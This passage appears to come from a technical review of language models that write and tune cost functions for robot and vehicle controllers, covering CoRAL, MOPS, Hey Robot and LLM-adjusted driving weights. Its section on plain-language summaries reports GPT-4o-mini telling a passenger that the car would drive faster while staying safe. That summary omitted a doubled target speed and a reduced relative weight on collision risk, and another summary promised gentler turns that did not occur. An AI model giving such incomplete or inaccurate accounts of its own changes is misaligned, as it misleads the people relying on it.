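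Suppose a judge correctly identifies 77% of successes and 77% of failures, and 20 out of 100 revised costs work. It will approve about 15 of the 20 good costs and 18 of the 80 bad ones. If the loop stops at the first approved cost, it will stop at a bad one more than half the time. With the same judge, this would happen much less often if most of the costs were good.

Specialized training helps mainly on familiar robots. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) fine-tuned a VLM on 52,598 recorded attempts, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on new recordings of the same type of arm. On robots and laboratories outside the training data, the fine-tuned model scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 89% of the time, compared with 90% for the original model. In FailBench, all five specialized detectors scored below the general models they were based on, although two of the gaps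 were tiny.

A simpler improvement is to show the model less of the scene. When Navasardyan and colleagues cropped the images to the part that showed whether the attempt had succeeded, Gemini 3 Flash's score rose by 2.3 percentage points. They didn't test any robot hands with separate fingers, so their figures are only a rough guide to the ball experiments. They also asked models only to judge whether an attempt had succeeded. To revise a cost, a model also has to work out why an attempt failed, and it can get the reason wrong even when it recognizes the failure.

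### Measurements and rehearsals

A simulator can provide much of the information missing from a video. In Lu and colleagues' system, GPT-5.6 Sol revises costs for a robot arm using six measured records from each failed simulation, including object and gripper positions, contact measurements, and the size of each residual. The system checks whether the task succeeded by applying the researchers' criteria to the simulator's exact data, so it doesn't rely on a VLM for this.

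Lu and colleagues ran 40 trials across four tabletop tasks. The first version of the cost succeeded in 26 trials. One round of feedback raised this to 34, a second to 36, and five rounds to 39. The researchers didn't test repeated tries without feedback, so some of this gain may come from having more attempts. Most of the gain came in the first round, which suggests that a long series of revisions is often unnecessary.

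Rehearsing in simulation also keeps the worst cost functions off the real robot. Each of Hess and colleagues' rounds ran the new weights for 30 seconds before GPT-4o could revise them. With the final flipping weights, the ball dropped about 16 times per round. A simulated ball can go straight back into the palm, but a real legged robot that fell that often could break. Some systems still carry part of this risk. CoRAL, for example, revises its costs from execution logs while the arm is working. Asking a person to confirm each change helps only if they can predict how the new weights will make the robot move.

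A trial in simulation is only as reliable as the simulator's physics. Lu and colleagues took 20 costs that had succeeded in simulation and ran each twice on a real arm, with the objects in new positions. The arm succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts. Most failures in three of the four tasks came from poor grasps, which the researchers suspect were due to inaccurate friction values that a VLM had estimated from the objects' appearance. A 3D-printed cup, for example, stayed in the simulated gripper but slipped out of the real one. More feedback from the same simulator wouldn't have revealed this problem, because the simulated grasp was already secure.

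## Contact-rich and long-horizon tasks

A robot arm can't always pick up an object directly. If a cutting board lies flat on a table, the gripper can't get a finger underneath, so the arm first has to push the board until its handle sticks out over the edge. This is hard for an optimizer because the right movement often raises the cost before lowering it. The pushing and lifting phases also need different costs.

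### Costs that rise before they fall

Suppose a robot's hand has to push a block 20 centimetres to the right, but the hand is touching the block's right side. The cost, with distances in metres, is:

cost = 10 · (block's distance from the goal) + 1 · (hand's distance from the block)

If the hand is 5 centimetres from the block's centre, the cost is 2.05. To push the block the right way, the hand has to go around to the left side. Say this takes one second and keeps the hand 10 centimetres from the block's centre, which raises the cost to 2.10. The hand then pushes the block at 10 centimetres per second, and the cost falls by 1 every second.

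An optimizer with a half-second horizon computes a cost of 2.10 for going around and 2.05 for staying, so the hand stays. Going around has the lower total cost only when the horizon is longer than about 1.3 seconds, because the hand needs 0.3 seconds of pushing to make up for the detour.

Real planners often use a shorter horizon than that. Lu and colleagues, whose system builds costs from a fixed list of terms, used a horizon of 1.2 seconds. A longer horizon makes each rollout slower to simulate. It also adds actions to choose, so a random sample is less likely to contain the whole detour and the push that follows. Dierking and colleagues plan to try adding a learned estimate of the cost beyond the horizon.

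*Push Anything* (2025) illustrates a similar trap with a T-shaped block. From one starting position, a short-horizon planner pushes the block the wrong way and raises the cost. If the hand first moves to a different spot, the same planner can line the block up with its target.

Venkatesh, Bianchini and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Global Contact-Implicit MPC via Sampling and Local Complementarity*, built a controller that looks for better places to push an object from. It builds on an existing planner that uses a simplified model of the contacts near the hand and that failed almost every time on its own. In each cycle, the new controller compares about three places for the hand, including its current one. It scores each place by adding a penalty for travel to the predicted cost of pushing from there. If another place is clearly better, the hand moves there without touching the object.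 If the object makes no progress for a while, the hand has to move anyway.

With a horizon of only 0.25 seconds, a real arm moved a six-pointed jack to 67 random target positions, one after another, in 109 seconds on average, without missing any. Each of the four runs ended when the arm hit the limits of its workspace. In simulation, moving the arm to a random new place succeeded in 32 of 50 attempts, while always moving it behind the object, as seen from the goal, succeeded in only 3 of 20.

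### How CoRAL writes a cost for contact

Venkatesh and colleagues' controller uses a cost written by people and finds places to touch by sampling. In CoRAL, which Cicek and colleagues presented at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2026, a language model writes the cost and suggests where to touch. The system uses GPT-4o, which was about two years old by then. It works as follows:

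1. A vision program called FoundationPose tracks the position and orientation of each object, using a 3D model that people supply in advance.
2. GPT-4o looks at an image of the scene and guesses each object's mass and friction. These guesses go into the planner's simulator.
3. In a separate call, GPT-4o writes the cost as a Python function. It can use any terms it likes, and it can divide the task into stages with different costs.
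4. GPT-4o also names up to three small regions on each object where contact looks promising. The system samples points from these regions and adds a cost term that pulls the hand towards one of them.
5. MPPI plans the motion, using 256 rollouts of 32 steps each.
6. If the robot keeps failing, GPT-4o reads a log of what happened. It can then correct the mass and friction, rewrite the cost or choose a new place to touch.

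After the system succeeds at a task, it also stores the cost function and contact points in memory, and it can start from them when it gets a similar task.

The pull towards the contact region is a soft penalty, so MPPI can settle on a nearby point if the hand can push better from there. This matters because GPT-4o's coordinates are imprecise. CoRAL also adjusts MPPI's temperature for every plan, which largely compensates for a language model getting the overall scale of the cost weights wrong.

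### Results on six tasks

Cicek and colleagues tested CoRAL in simulation with random object positions, masses and friction. Each number is the count of successes in 10 trials:

| Task | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | Language to Rewards | CoRAL | Expert, one cost | Expert, staged costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a cutting board, then pick it up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Pick up a box | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
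| Pick and place in clutter | 9 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Push with a constant force | 0 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Flip a box | 1 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Flip a box against a wall | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 9 |

Every method could pick up a box, but they differed on the four tasks where the robot has to control how it presses on something.

The end-to-end policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, ran with weights trained on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks that doesn't include flipping a box against a wall. Their zeros show that they didn't transfer to unfamiliar contact tasks, but not that such policies can't do these tasks when trained on them. In *Contact Harness*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 on 50 demonstrations of each of their own tasks, and it then pivoted a box against a low wall in 9 of 10 simulated trials. The box and wall weren't the same as CoRAL's, but the gap between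 0 and 9 suggests that most of the difference came from training on the task.

With only 10 trials, the success rates are very uncertain. A method that succeeds 5 times out of 10 could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. The gap between 7 and 1 successes on the wall flip is unlikely to be luck, but the gap between CoRAL's 7 and the 3 for the expert's single cost function could be.

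Cicek and colleagues also removed parts of CoRAL one at a time:

| Version | Push, then pick | Pick up box | Clutter | Constant force | Flip | Wall flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 5 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| No memory | 2 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| No revisions | 0 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| One model call for both vision and planning | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No pose tracker | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

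Without revisions, CoRAL did about as well as Language to Rewards on the four contact tasks and worse in clutter. Its advantage over the older system therefore seems to come mainly from the revisions it makes after failures. Letting GPT-4o write any cost function made little difference on the first attempt.

The effect of the memory is less clear. The drop from 5 to 2 successes on the cutting board may be chance, since two equally good systems would differ by three or more successes roughly a quarter of the time. The memory also makes the full system's scores harder to interpret, because a later trial can start from a cost that worked in an earlier one. The row without memory is probably a better guide to how the robot would perform on a new task.

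### One cost or several

Cicek and colleagues had a human expert design costs for the same MPPI planner. The robot never managed to push the cutting board and then pick it up when the expert used one cost for the whole task, but it succeeded 8 times out of 10 with a separate cost for each stage. On the wall flip, staging raised the expert's score from 3 to 9. Staging therefore matters whoever writes the cost, and a better language model wouldn't remove the need for it. One cost was nearly enough for the ordinary flip and the constant push, where the expert scored 9 without stages.

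CoRAL's published cost function for the cutting board helps to explain the zero. One term, with a weight of 12, pulls the hand towards the point where it should push. Another, with a weight of 20, pulls it towards the handle. If both terms were always active, each centimetre the hand moved towards the handle would reduce the second term by 0.20 and increase the first by at most 0.12, so together they would draw the hand straight to the handle while the board was still flat on the table.

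GPT-4o avoided this with a switch r, which moves from 0 to 1 as the handle clears the edge and the board comes to rest. Without its terms for contact, gripper alignment, unwanted board movement, effort and time, the cost is:

cost = (1 − r) · (12 · d_push − 18 · o) + r · (20 · d_pick − 32 · h)

Here d_push and d_pick are the hand's distances from the pushing point and the handle, in metres. The overhang o runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the handle sticks out far enough, and h is how far the board has risen, in metres.

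With this switch, finishing the first stage can raise the cost. When the board is halfway out and r is still near 0, the overhang term lowers the cost by 9. That reduction disappears as r approaches 1, and lifting the board by 10 centimetres lowers the cost by only 3.2. A planner with a short horizon may therefore stop just before the switch. If the program changes stages outright, the optimizer uses only the current stage's cost, so it can't compare costs across the two stages.

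GPT-4o sometimes wrote incomplete switching conditions. In one example, the arm was to start picking up the board once the board's edge extended a small distance past the table's edge. The arm could then reach for the handle when too little of the handle was exposed. Cicek and colleagues suggest measuring the overhang of the handle itself and also requiring the board to have almost stopped moving.

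The other common error was unbalanced weights. In some costs, one weight was 1,000 times another, so the smaller term had almost no effect on MPPI. To prevent this, Cicek and colleagues told GPT-4o to justify each weight and usually keep it between 0.1 and 10. The published cutting-board cost still has weights from 0.001 to 32. By their estimate, these structural errors occurred in under 10% of trials, but the errors did more harm than small mistakes in the weights.

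### Choosing where to touch

To test the contact regions, Cicek and colleagues ran the wall flip with and without them, using the same GPT-4o cost function. With a suggested region, the hand went to the right corner of the box and finished in 32 control steps, travelling 1.33 metres. Without one, it wandered around the workspace, took 199 steps and travelled 3.69 metres.

MPPI also used a 32-step planning horizon in these experiments. If the steps are the same length, the guided flip fit within one horizon and the unguided flip took more than six. This is what we would expect from the block example, since a hand that starts in the right place can lower the cost almost immediately.

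However, the figures seem to describe one run of each version. A good contact point also isn't enough, since CoRAL without revisions flipped the box against the wall in only 2 of 10 trials, even though it still had GPT-4o's suggestions.

CoRAL passes its suggestion to the planner through the cost. *TACTIC* (2026) argues that a sampler can adapt slowly when it receives information about contact only through the cost. TACTIC's controller instead varies its random samples more in the directions that press into or pull away from whatever the arm is touching.

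*Global Sampling-Based Trajectory Optimization for Contact-Rich Manipulation via KernelSOS* (2026) uses one method to find a plan and MPPI to refine it. The first method smooths the cost to remove some of the small dips, then searches the smoothed cost over a wide range of actions.

*Dexterous Contact-Rich Manipulation via the Contact Trust Region* (2025) plans a chain of contact positions for goals too far away to reach within any practical planning horizon. While the object is at rest, the robot can let go and move to the next position without predicting contact forces.

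A language model could work well with these methods by suggesting several places to touch. A controller like Venkatesh and colleagues' could then compare the predicted cost of each before moving the hand, which would reduce the harm from a bad suggestion.

### What the planner has to know

GPT-4o's guesses about physics were poor. When it guessed the masses of simulated cutting boards weighing between 0.4 and 0.8 kilograms, its average error across 100 boards was 0.29 kilograms. Always guessing 0.6 kilograms would have given an average error of 0.10. After four rounds of correction from the log, GPT-4o's average error fell to 0.11.

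These corrections still seemed to help, as success on the cutting-board task rose from 2 to 5 out of 10. To find out what else was limiting the system, Cicek and colleagues gave the planner perfect information:

| What the planner knew | Successes in 10 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's first guesses at mass and friction | 2 |
| GPT-4o's guesses after correction | 5 |
| True mass and friction | 5 |
| True object positions | 7 |
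| True positions, mass and friction | 8 |

With perfect information, CoRAL achieved 8, matching the expert's staged costs. So locating the board may have been a bigger problem on this task than writing the cost, though the samples are again small.

The tracker was usually accurate to within 5 millimetres, but it sometimes lost the board when the hand covered it, which tends to happen during contact. Replanning can make up for a wrong mass, but if the position is wrong, the next plan starts from the wrong place.

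The real-robot tests avoided this weakness by replacing FoundationPose with a six-camera motion-capture system. They used a Franka arm and the same six tasks. The arm pushed and picked up the cutting board in 4 of 10 trials, flipped the box in 7 and flipped it against the wall in 6. It kept a steady push of about 5 newtons in 9 trials and succeeded every time at the two pick-and-place tasks. A robot relying on an ordinary camera might do worse.

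### Staged costs from a fixed list

In November 2026, Lu and colleagues compared their staged costs with two older systems, Language to Rewards and CoRAL, using GPT-5.6 Sol for all three. They had to rebuild CoRAL from its paper because its code wasn't fully available. On their four tabletop tasks, Language to Rewards succeeded in 11 of 40 simulated trials and the rebuilt CoRAL in 31. Lu and colleagues' system succeeded in 26 at the first attempt and 36 with up to two rounds of feedback.

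Language to Rewards evidently did poorly even with the stronger model. Lu and colleagues' method scored 26 on its first attempt, still more than twice Language to Rewards' 11. This is the fairest comparison, since neither method had feedback from a failed run.

This study also provides some of the evidence missing from the earlier comparisons of fixed lists and free-form costs. GPT-5.6 Sol normally chose from a fixed list of 12 terms, including keeping hold of an object and touching a target with a tool. When Lu and colleagues took the list away, first-attempt successes fell from 26 to 14. A good list seems to help even a strong model, at least when the tasks involve contact. But this list suits these tasks unusually well. For instance, the term for touching a target with a tool is just what the robot needs to push a box with a blackboard eraser.

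Before the first run, GPT-5.6 Sol also reviews its own program, checking among other things whether each stage can start from the position where the previous one ends. This review raised first-attempt successes from 20 to 26, but didn't change the total number of successes after two rounds of feedback. The review can detect contradictions between stages, but not physical problems such as a cup slipping.

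One weakness of these programs is that they can't return to a completed stage, even if the robot drops the eraser after grasping it. If a later stage includes a term for holding the eraser, the optimizer might make the robot pick it up again, but Lu and colleagues describe any such recovery as incidental.

The comparison included ReKep, in which a vision-language model writes constraints on points in the scene. ReKep's planner assumes that a grasped object moves rigidly with the gripper and doesn't simulate contact. ReKep placed the eraser on a box in 9 of 10 trials but never succeeded in pushing the box by hand. The constraints may have been adequate, but the planner could not predict how the box would move when pushed.

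### Combining costs with task planning

Task and motion planning is an older approach to long robot tasks. A program searches for a sequence of actions, such as grasp, move and place, and checks that the robot has a feasible motion for each one. Engineers traditionally write the rules that turn each action into a motion problem.

Language models can now do some of this work. *Search, Ground, Plan* (2026) reviews several examples. OWL-TAMP uses a vision-language model to write constraints for the planner, and VLM-TAMP uses one to propose intermediate goals, so the planner can search shorter stretches of the task. LLM³ uses a language model to revise the sequence of actions when the motion planner fails. *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (2025) groups ReKep with other systems that turn language into geometric goals, such as VoxPoser, which builds 3D maps of where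 the robot should and shouldn't go.

MOPS, the system in *Meta-Optimization and Program Search using Language Models for Task and Motion Planning*, has three levels. First, GPT-4o-mini selects the constraints and guesses initial values for them, such as where a push should start. CMA-ES, a search method, then tries many variations of those values. For each variation, the third level finds a smooth path that satisfies the constraints, and a simulator tests the result.

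The simulator runs the complete motion, so a movement's later benefits count in full even if it raises the cost at first. The system tries up to 1,500 sets of numbers for each answer from GPT-4o-mini. It then reports the best cost and the final positions to the model, which can choose different constraints up to twice.

MOPS matched or beat two earlier methods on all six tasks, with five runs of each. The tasks included pushing blocks into a line or a circle and drawing shapes on a tilted whiteboard so that they looked right from above. One of the earlier methods, Code-as-Policies, couldn't complete any of the drawings because the language model's first guesses were too imprecise and nothing corrected them. Among the ways of tuning the numbers, CMA-ES was best on four tasks, but random sampling was good enough when GPT-4o-mini's guess was already close.

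MOPS also requires the exact position of everything in the scene, and people still have to write the cost function that measures success at each task. That function has the same role as the fitness function in Eureka, so the language model chooses only how to reach a goal that people have defined.

Dividing a task into parts can also help with reinforcement learning. In *LEACL* (2026), a language model splits a long task into subgoals and provides the information needed to generate a training curriculum for each. The robot then needs a reward only for completing the task, so nobody has to write a detailed reward for every movement.

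### Contact without a written cost

The newest language models can handle some contact tasks without any cost function. In Shan and colleagues' system, GPT-6 Astra receives camera images and force readings, then commands one small movement or a short series of them. A fast lower-level controller lets the arm yield when it meets resistance and discards any part of a movement that would exceed a set force limit.

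A real Franka arm successfully pivoted objects in all 10 trials, averaging 266 seconds. CoRAL's real arm took about 25 seconds for the wall flip but succeeded only 6 times. The comparison is rough because the objects differed and the language models were about two years apart. Much of the time difference comes from waiting for the model, since reasoning took about 85% of the time across Shan and colleagues' experiments.

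People also helped the model by writing instructions that listed the steps of each task and how to tell when it was complete. Without these instructions, successes fell from 10 to 8 in simulated pivoting and from 10 to 0 in wiping a surface. When Shan and colleagues removed the force limit and the arm's ability to give way, successes in pivoting fell to 6.

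## Setting cost weights for driving and navigation

A car or delivery robot should touch only the ground, so its cost function avoids most of the difficulties of contact. Engineers broadly agree on which terms the function needs, but they can't set the weights in advance, because a passenger who feels sick wants a different ride from one who is late for a flight. Most language-model systems for driving therefore keep a fixed set of terms and adjust their weights.

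### The usual driving cost

The driving system that Martinez-Baselga and colleagues published in June 2026 has a typical set of terms:

- Lane tracking: how far the car is from the path it should follow.
- Speed: the gap between the car's speed and a target speed.
- Steering: how sharply the wheels are turned.
- Effort: how hard the car accelerates or brakes, and how quickly it changes its steering.
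- Collision risk: the estimated probability of hitting another vehicle.

For the last term, the system predicts where each nearby vehicle might go and estimates the chance that the car will overlap with at least one of them. The penalty grows in proportion to that chance up to 5%. Above 5%, the planner adds a very large penalty that the language model can't change.

Suppose a car is following a truck at 9 metres per second and its target speed is 10. Overtaking would let it reach 10, with a 3% risk of collision. The researchers' default weights are 2.2 for speed and 100 for risk. If the speed error is squared and the other terms are ignored, following the truck has a cost of 2.2 × 1² = 2.2 and overtaking has a cost of 100 × 0.03 = 3, so the car stays behind. With a speed weight of 4, following would have a cost of 4 and the car would overtake.

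Raising the target speed can have the same effect. With the original weights and a target of 11, following has a cost of 2.2 × 2² = 8.8 and overtaking has a cost of 2.2 × 1² + 3 = 5.2, so the planner overtakes. A passenger would find this car pushy and the one that follows patient, although both use the same planner and cost terms.

### From presets to ratings

Early systems gave the language model only a few settings to choose from. *ChatMPC* (Miyaoka, Inoue and Nii, 2023) let a person type corrections for a simulated cleaning robot that had to drive around vases and toys. Sentence-BERT, a small language model, turned each correction into an embedding, and a classifier sorted it into one of four classes: further from the vase, closer to the vase, further from the toy or closer to the toy.

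ChatMPC left the cost weights fixed and changed a constraint. Let h be the squared distance to an obstacle minus the square of a safety margin. The planner had to satisfy:

h at the next step ≥ (1 − γ) · h now

γ started at 0.4, which meant that h could fall by at most 40% in each 0.2-second step. The instruction "Separate from the vase" halved γ for vases to 0.2, so the robot took a wider path around them. The instruction "You don't have to be so careful about the toy" doubled γ for toys to 0.8. The new values still applied when the robot moved to a different room layout.

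The published update rule sets no upper limit on γ. If the person made the remark about the toy twice, γ would reach 1.6. The factor 1 − γ would then be negative, and the constraint would allow the robot inside the safety margin.

In *LanguageMPC*, Sha, Mu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 a larger part in driving a simulated car. GPT-3.5 read a text description of the traffic, picked out the vehicles that mattered and predicted their routes. It then suggested a range of acceleration and steering, and selected cost weights from a preset pool. One cost term penalized any departure from the suggested action. At a left turn across oncoming traffic, for example, GPT-3.5 could suggest stopping and put a large weight on that term. The car would then wait, even though its reference path continued through the junction.

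Presets are predictable, but a passenger may want something between two of them. *Hey Robot* therefore uses a finer scale.

### Rating each term from 0 to 10

Martinez-Baselga, de Groot and colleagues (2024), in *Hey Robot! Personalizing Robot Navigation through Model Predictive Control*, used GPT-4o-mini to adjust the cost function of a wheeled robot that moves among people. GPT-4o-mini checks whether the current cost function has the terms needed for each new instruction. If the terms are there, the model rates the importance of each from 0 to 10. If they aren't, as when a robot on a fixed path has to follow a person, the model writes new cost code and then rates its terms.

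The researchers asked for ratings because they consider language models unreliable at choosing raw weights. GPT-4o-mini sets target speeds and safe distances directly because they have a physical meaning.

The researchers tried each instruction 10 times:

| Instruction | GPT-4o-mini's job | Successes in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the path | Write a cost | 10 |
| Reach the goal | Write a cost | 10 |
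| Maximize the distance to the closest human | Write a cost | 9 |
| Minimize the distance to the closest human | Write a cost | 10 |
| Go to the goal while keeping a safe distance from humans | Write a cost | 9 |
| Follow the closest human | Write a cost | 10 |
| Be faster | Rate the terms | 10 |
| Take more distance to humans | Rate the terms | 10 |
| Stick to the path | Rate the terms | 10 |
| Be smoother | Rate the terms | 8 |
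| Increase rotation capabilities | Rate the terms | 10 |
| You can rotate more | Rate the terms | 10 |

These rates are high for a small model, but an output counted as a success if the code ran and had the right terms, or if the weights and targets moved in the right direction. The rates don't measure whether a robot then behaved as the person wanted.

The failures also differ in seriousness. In one of the two failed costs, GPT-4o-mini hard-coded the safe distance, so later instructions couldn't adjust it. In the other, it minimized the distance to the closest person instead of maximizing it, which would send the robot towards someone it should avoid. The planner has a separate constraint against collisions, so the robot should still stop short of the person.

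Code that counts as a success can also contain errors. The paper's safe-distance term compares a squared distance with an unsquared one, and it applies only when the person is further away than the threshold, so as printed it would draw the robot closer to the person. This may be a misprint, but few users would notice such a mistake in working code.

A change of ratings took about 3 seconds to reach the robot, and a new cost took about 7.

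### What dividing by the mean does

*Hey Robot* and the 2026 driving system both divide each rating by the average of all the ratings. The driving system also multiplies the result by a default weight that experts tuned by hand:

weight = default weight × rating / average rating

The division keeps the overall size of the cost roughly steady, which matters for MPPI, the driving system's optimizer. But it also means a rating alone doesn't determine its weight.

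Dividing each rating by the average rating to get its weight caused both failures on "be smoother". GPT-4o-mini raised the ratings for smooth acceleration and turning, but it raised the ratings for following the path even more. For example, suppose all five terms start with a rating of 5, so each has a weight of 1. If the two smoothness ratings rise to 7, the two path ratings rise to 9 and the speed rating stays at 5, the average is 7.4. Each smoothness weight is then 7 / 7.4 = 0.95, slightly lower than before.

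In the driving system, GPT-4o-mini rates six terms and sets the target speed. Two of the test messages were "I'm feeling dizzy" and "We are very late, please be quick". The average rating was 5.83 for the dizzy passenger and 4.33 for the late one, which gives these weights:

| Term | Default weight | Dizzy: rating | Dizzy: weight | Very late: rating | Very late: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
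| Lane tracking | 300 | 5 | 257 | 4 | 277 |
| Speed | 2.2 | 5 | 1.89 | 9 | 4.57 |
| Steering angle | 2.0 | 6 | 2.06 | 3 | 1.38 |
| Steering rate | 0.1 | 7 | 0.12 | 3 | 0.07 |
| Acceleration | 0.5 | 7 | 0.60 | 2 | 0.23 |
| Collision risk | 100 | 5 | 86 | 5 | 115 |

GPT-4o-mini rated collision risk 5 for both passengers. The collision-risk weight still rose by a third, from 100 × 5 / 5.83 = 86 for the dizzy passenger to 100 × 5 / 4.33 = 115 for the late one, because the model lowered most of the other ratings. The lane-tracking weight also rose, although its rating fell from 5 to 4.

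The planner trades risk against speed, and the speed weight rose much more than the collision weight, so the late passenger does not get a more careful car. The collision weight is about 45 times the speed weight for the dizzy passenger and only 25 times for the late one.

The target speed shifts this trade-off further. It was 10 metres per second for the dizzy passenger and 20 for the late one, while the car averaged about 3.5 in the test traffic. If the planner squares the speed error, as *Hey Robot* does, going from 3.5 to 4.5 metres per second lowers the speed penalty by about 23 for the dizzy passenger and 146 for the late one. The adjustable risk penalty can't exceed 5.8 in either case, because it applies only up to a probability of 5%. So the planner would accept almost any risk below 5% to gain 1 metre per second, and only the fixed penalty above that level would limit the risk it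 takes.

The formula has a few other consequences:

- Rating every term 10 gives the same weights as rating every term 5, so a request for more care in every respect can cancel itself out.
- With ratings from 1 to 10, the collision weight can range from about 12 to 400. The prompt also allows a rating of 0, which would switch off the adjustable penalty.
- The experts' default weights return only when all the ratings are equal. When the dizzy passenger felt better and asked for normal driving, GPT-4o-mini rated speed 7 and everything else 5. This made the speed weight about 31% higher than the default.

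### How the robot and the car moved

In *Hey Robot*, instructions changed the robot's speed a lot. The researchers simulated a corridor with pedestrians 10 times for each instruction, and the robot never hit anyone. It averaged 2.49 metres per second when they asked it only to follow the path, 1.38 when they added "Drive carefully" and 1.41 when they told it that it was in a hospital.

With the instruction "Drive carefully", the robot's closest approach to a pedestrian averaged 0.15 metres, compared with 0.22 without it. The usual path-following cost has no term for distance from people, so GPT-4o-mini could only make the robot's motion slower and smoother. When the instruction asked for at least 1.5 metres from pedestrians, the closest approach rose to an average of 1.16 metres, still short of the target.

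The car in the 2026 study had less freedom. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues used scenes from nuPlan, a driving dataset, and had the car merge into a lane of moving traffic after each message. These are five of the eight results:

| Message | Average speed (m/s) | Average acceleration (m/s²) | Average steering rate (rad/s) | Time to merge (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I'm feeling dizzy. | 3.33 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 10.2 |
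| I'm feeling better now, you can drive normally. | 3.50 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 10.0 |
| Be conservative. | 3.14 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 10.4 |
| But don't be too slow. | 3.26 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 10.3 |
| We are very late, please be quick. | 3.52 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 10.0 |

The speeds differ in the expected order, but only slightly, because the car had to adjust to the vehicles around it. Doubling the target speed from 10 to 20 raised the average speed from 3.50 to 3.52 metres per second and didn't shorten the merge.

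The comfort results are worse. The dizzy passenger's car accelerated and steered slightly more than the one told to drive normally, although the paper says requests for comfort led to gentler acceleration and steering. "Be conservative" produced as much acceleration as "We are very late". These small differences may be chance, because the paper gives one figure per message with no measure of spread and MPPI is partly random, but even then the results don't show that the dizzy passenger got a smoother ride.

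GPT-4o-mini responded appropriately to the messages, raising the ratings for gentle steering and acceleration when the passenger felt dizzy. However, the weights had only a weak effect on the car's motion. A newer language model wouldn't necessarily fix this, because traffic would still limit how the car could move.

### What the plain-language summary leaves out

GPT-4o-mini writes a short description for the passenger to confirm, and the passenger never sees the ratings. For "We are very late", it wrote that the car would speed up, respond faster and have "a bit more freedom in steering", while still being cautious about safety.

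A passenger who read only this would not learn that the new target speed was 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), twice the target for normal driving. The reassurance about safety has some basis, since the collision weight did rise, but it omits that collision risk now counted for much less relative to speed.

GPT-4o-mini had little basis for describing the trade-off, because the published prompt calls the ratings "weights" and doesn't mention that the system later divides them by their average. Even an engineer who checked the ratings might see an unchanged 5 for collision risk and think its weight was unchanged too.

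GPT-4o-mini also writes the description without simulating the drive. It wrote that the dizzy passenger would get "gentler turns", but the car's average steering rate was slightly higher than in normal driving. The planner could simulate the merge under the old and new weights and report the difference. In this traffic, the passenger who was running late would have learned that hurrying saved no time and raised the steering rate by about 37%, and might well have declined the change.

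### Comparisons with fixed weights

The 2026 driving study didn't include a run with the default weights, so it can't show whether adjusting the weights improved the driving. Three other studies compared a language model's settings with fixed ones.

Sha and colleagues tested LanguageMPC in 125 difficult simulated scenes, 25 for each of five kinds of traffic. The same planner with fixed weights had 13 collisions and failed to arrive within 200 seconds in 15 scenes. LanguageMPC had 3 collisions and 3 late arrivals. (The paper's text claims no collisions, but its table lists three in emergency obstacle avoidance.)

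This is a large improvement, though part of it came from waiting longer. The average time to cross a junction without traffic lights rose from 30.7 to 42.2 seconds. The study did not include a fixed planner with more cautious weights, which might have narrowed the gap.

The study does not isolate the effect of the weights, because the researchers always tested them together with the action GPT-3.5 suggested. At junctions without lights, the planner's overall cost, which combines delay and danger, was 235.6 with fixed weights, 167.8 when GPT-3.5 supplied only the weights and the suggested action, and 145.7 with the full system. The suggestion to stop may have mattered more than the weights. At roundabouts, the full system barely lowered the cost, from 112.7 to 110.3.

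#### A language model on board

Baumann, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models*, ran the language model on board a one-tenth-scale racing car, so it did not rely on an internet connection. The model periodically uses about two seconds of driving data to check whether the car is doing what the person asked. If it isn't, the model writes an instruction such as "increase speed", and a second call turns that into new MPC weights and limits.

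The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model small enough for the car's computer. They trained it further on examples from GPT-4o and added written hints about the controller's parameters to its prompt. They then compared it in simulation with the controller's default settings. The figures are average errors, so lower is better:

| Instruction and measure | Default settings | Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5, compressed |
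|---|---|---|---|
| Keep away from the walls (metres from the centre line) | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.43 |
| Drive at 1.25 m/s (speed error in m/s) | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Reverse at 1 m/s (speed error in m/s) | 4.6 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Drive less jerkily (acceleration in m/s²) | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The 52.2% average improvement that the paper highlights came from the uncompressed model, which took about 30 seconds to answer on the car's computer. The compressed version took 5.5 seconds and improved on the defaults by 46.8%, but it didn't make the driving any smoother.

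The comparison also favors the language model, because the default controller never received the instructions. For example, when the goal is to reverse, a default controller that keeps driving the car forwards will have a large error. The results show that Qwen2.5 could carry out a request, but not that it chose better settings than an engineer would have for the same request.

The small Qwen2.5 model needed the hints and further training. Without them, it improved on the defaults by only 0.5% on average. GPT-4o improved on the defaults by 20.2% without hints and 46.3% with hints. In about 13% of test cases, the compressed Qwen2.5 misjudged whether the car was following its instruction. Such an error could trigger an unnecessary change or prevent a necessary one.

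#### A tracked robot on stairs

In *Language-Guided Terrain-Adaptive Neural MPC for Autonomous Traversal of Articulated Tracked Robots*, Gan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a search-and-rescue robot with tracks and movable flippers that help it climb. A neural network predicts how the robot will move over the terrain, and MPC plans 1.2 seconds ahead. When an operator gives an instruction, the language model Qwen-Plus uses the robot's recent motion to propose limited changes to the cost weights and other settings.

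The researchers ran each controller three times on each of three simulated obstacles. They scored tilt, swinging and impact from 0 to 1, with lower scores being better. The averages of the three scores are:

| Obstacle | Fixed settings | Settings adjusted by Qwen-Plus | Policy trained by RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single block | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Stairs, going up | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| Stairs, going down | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.59 |

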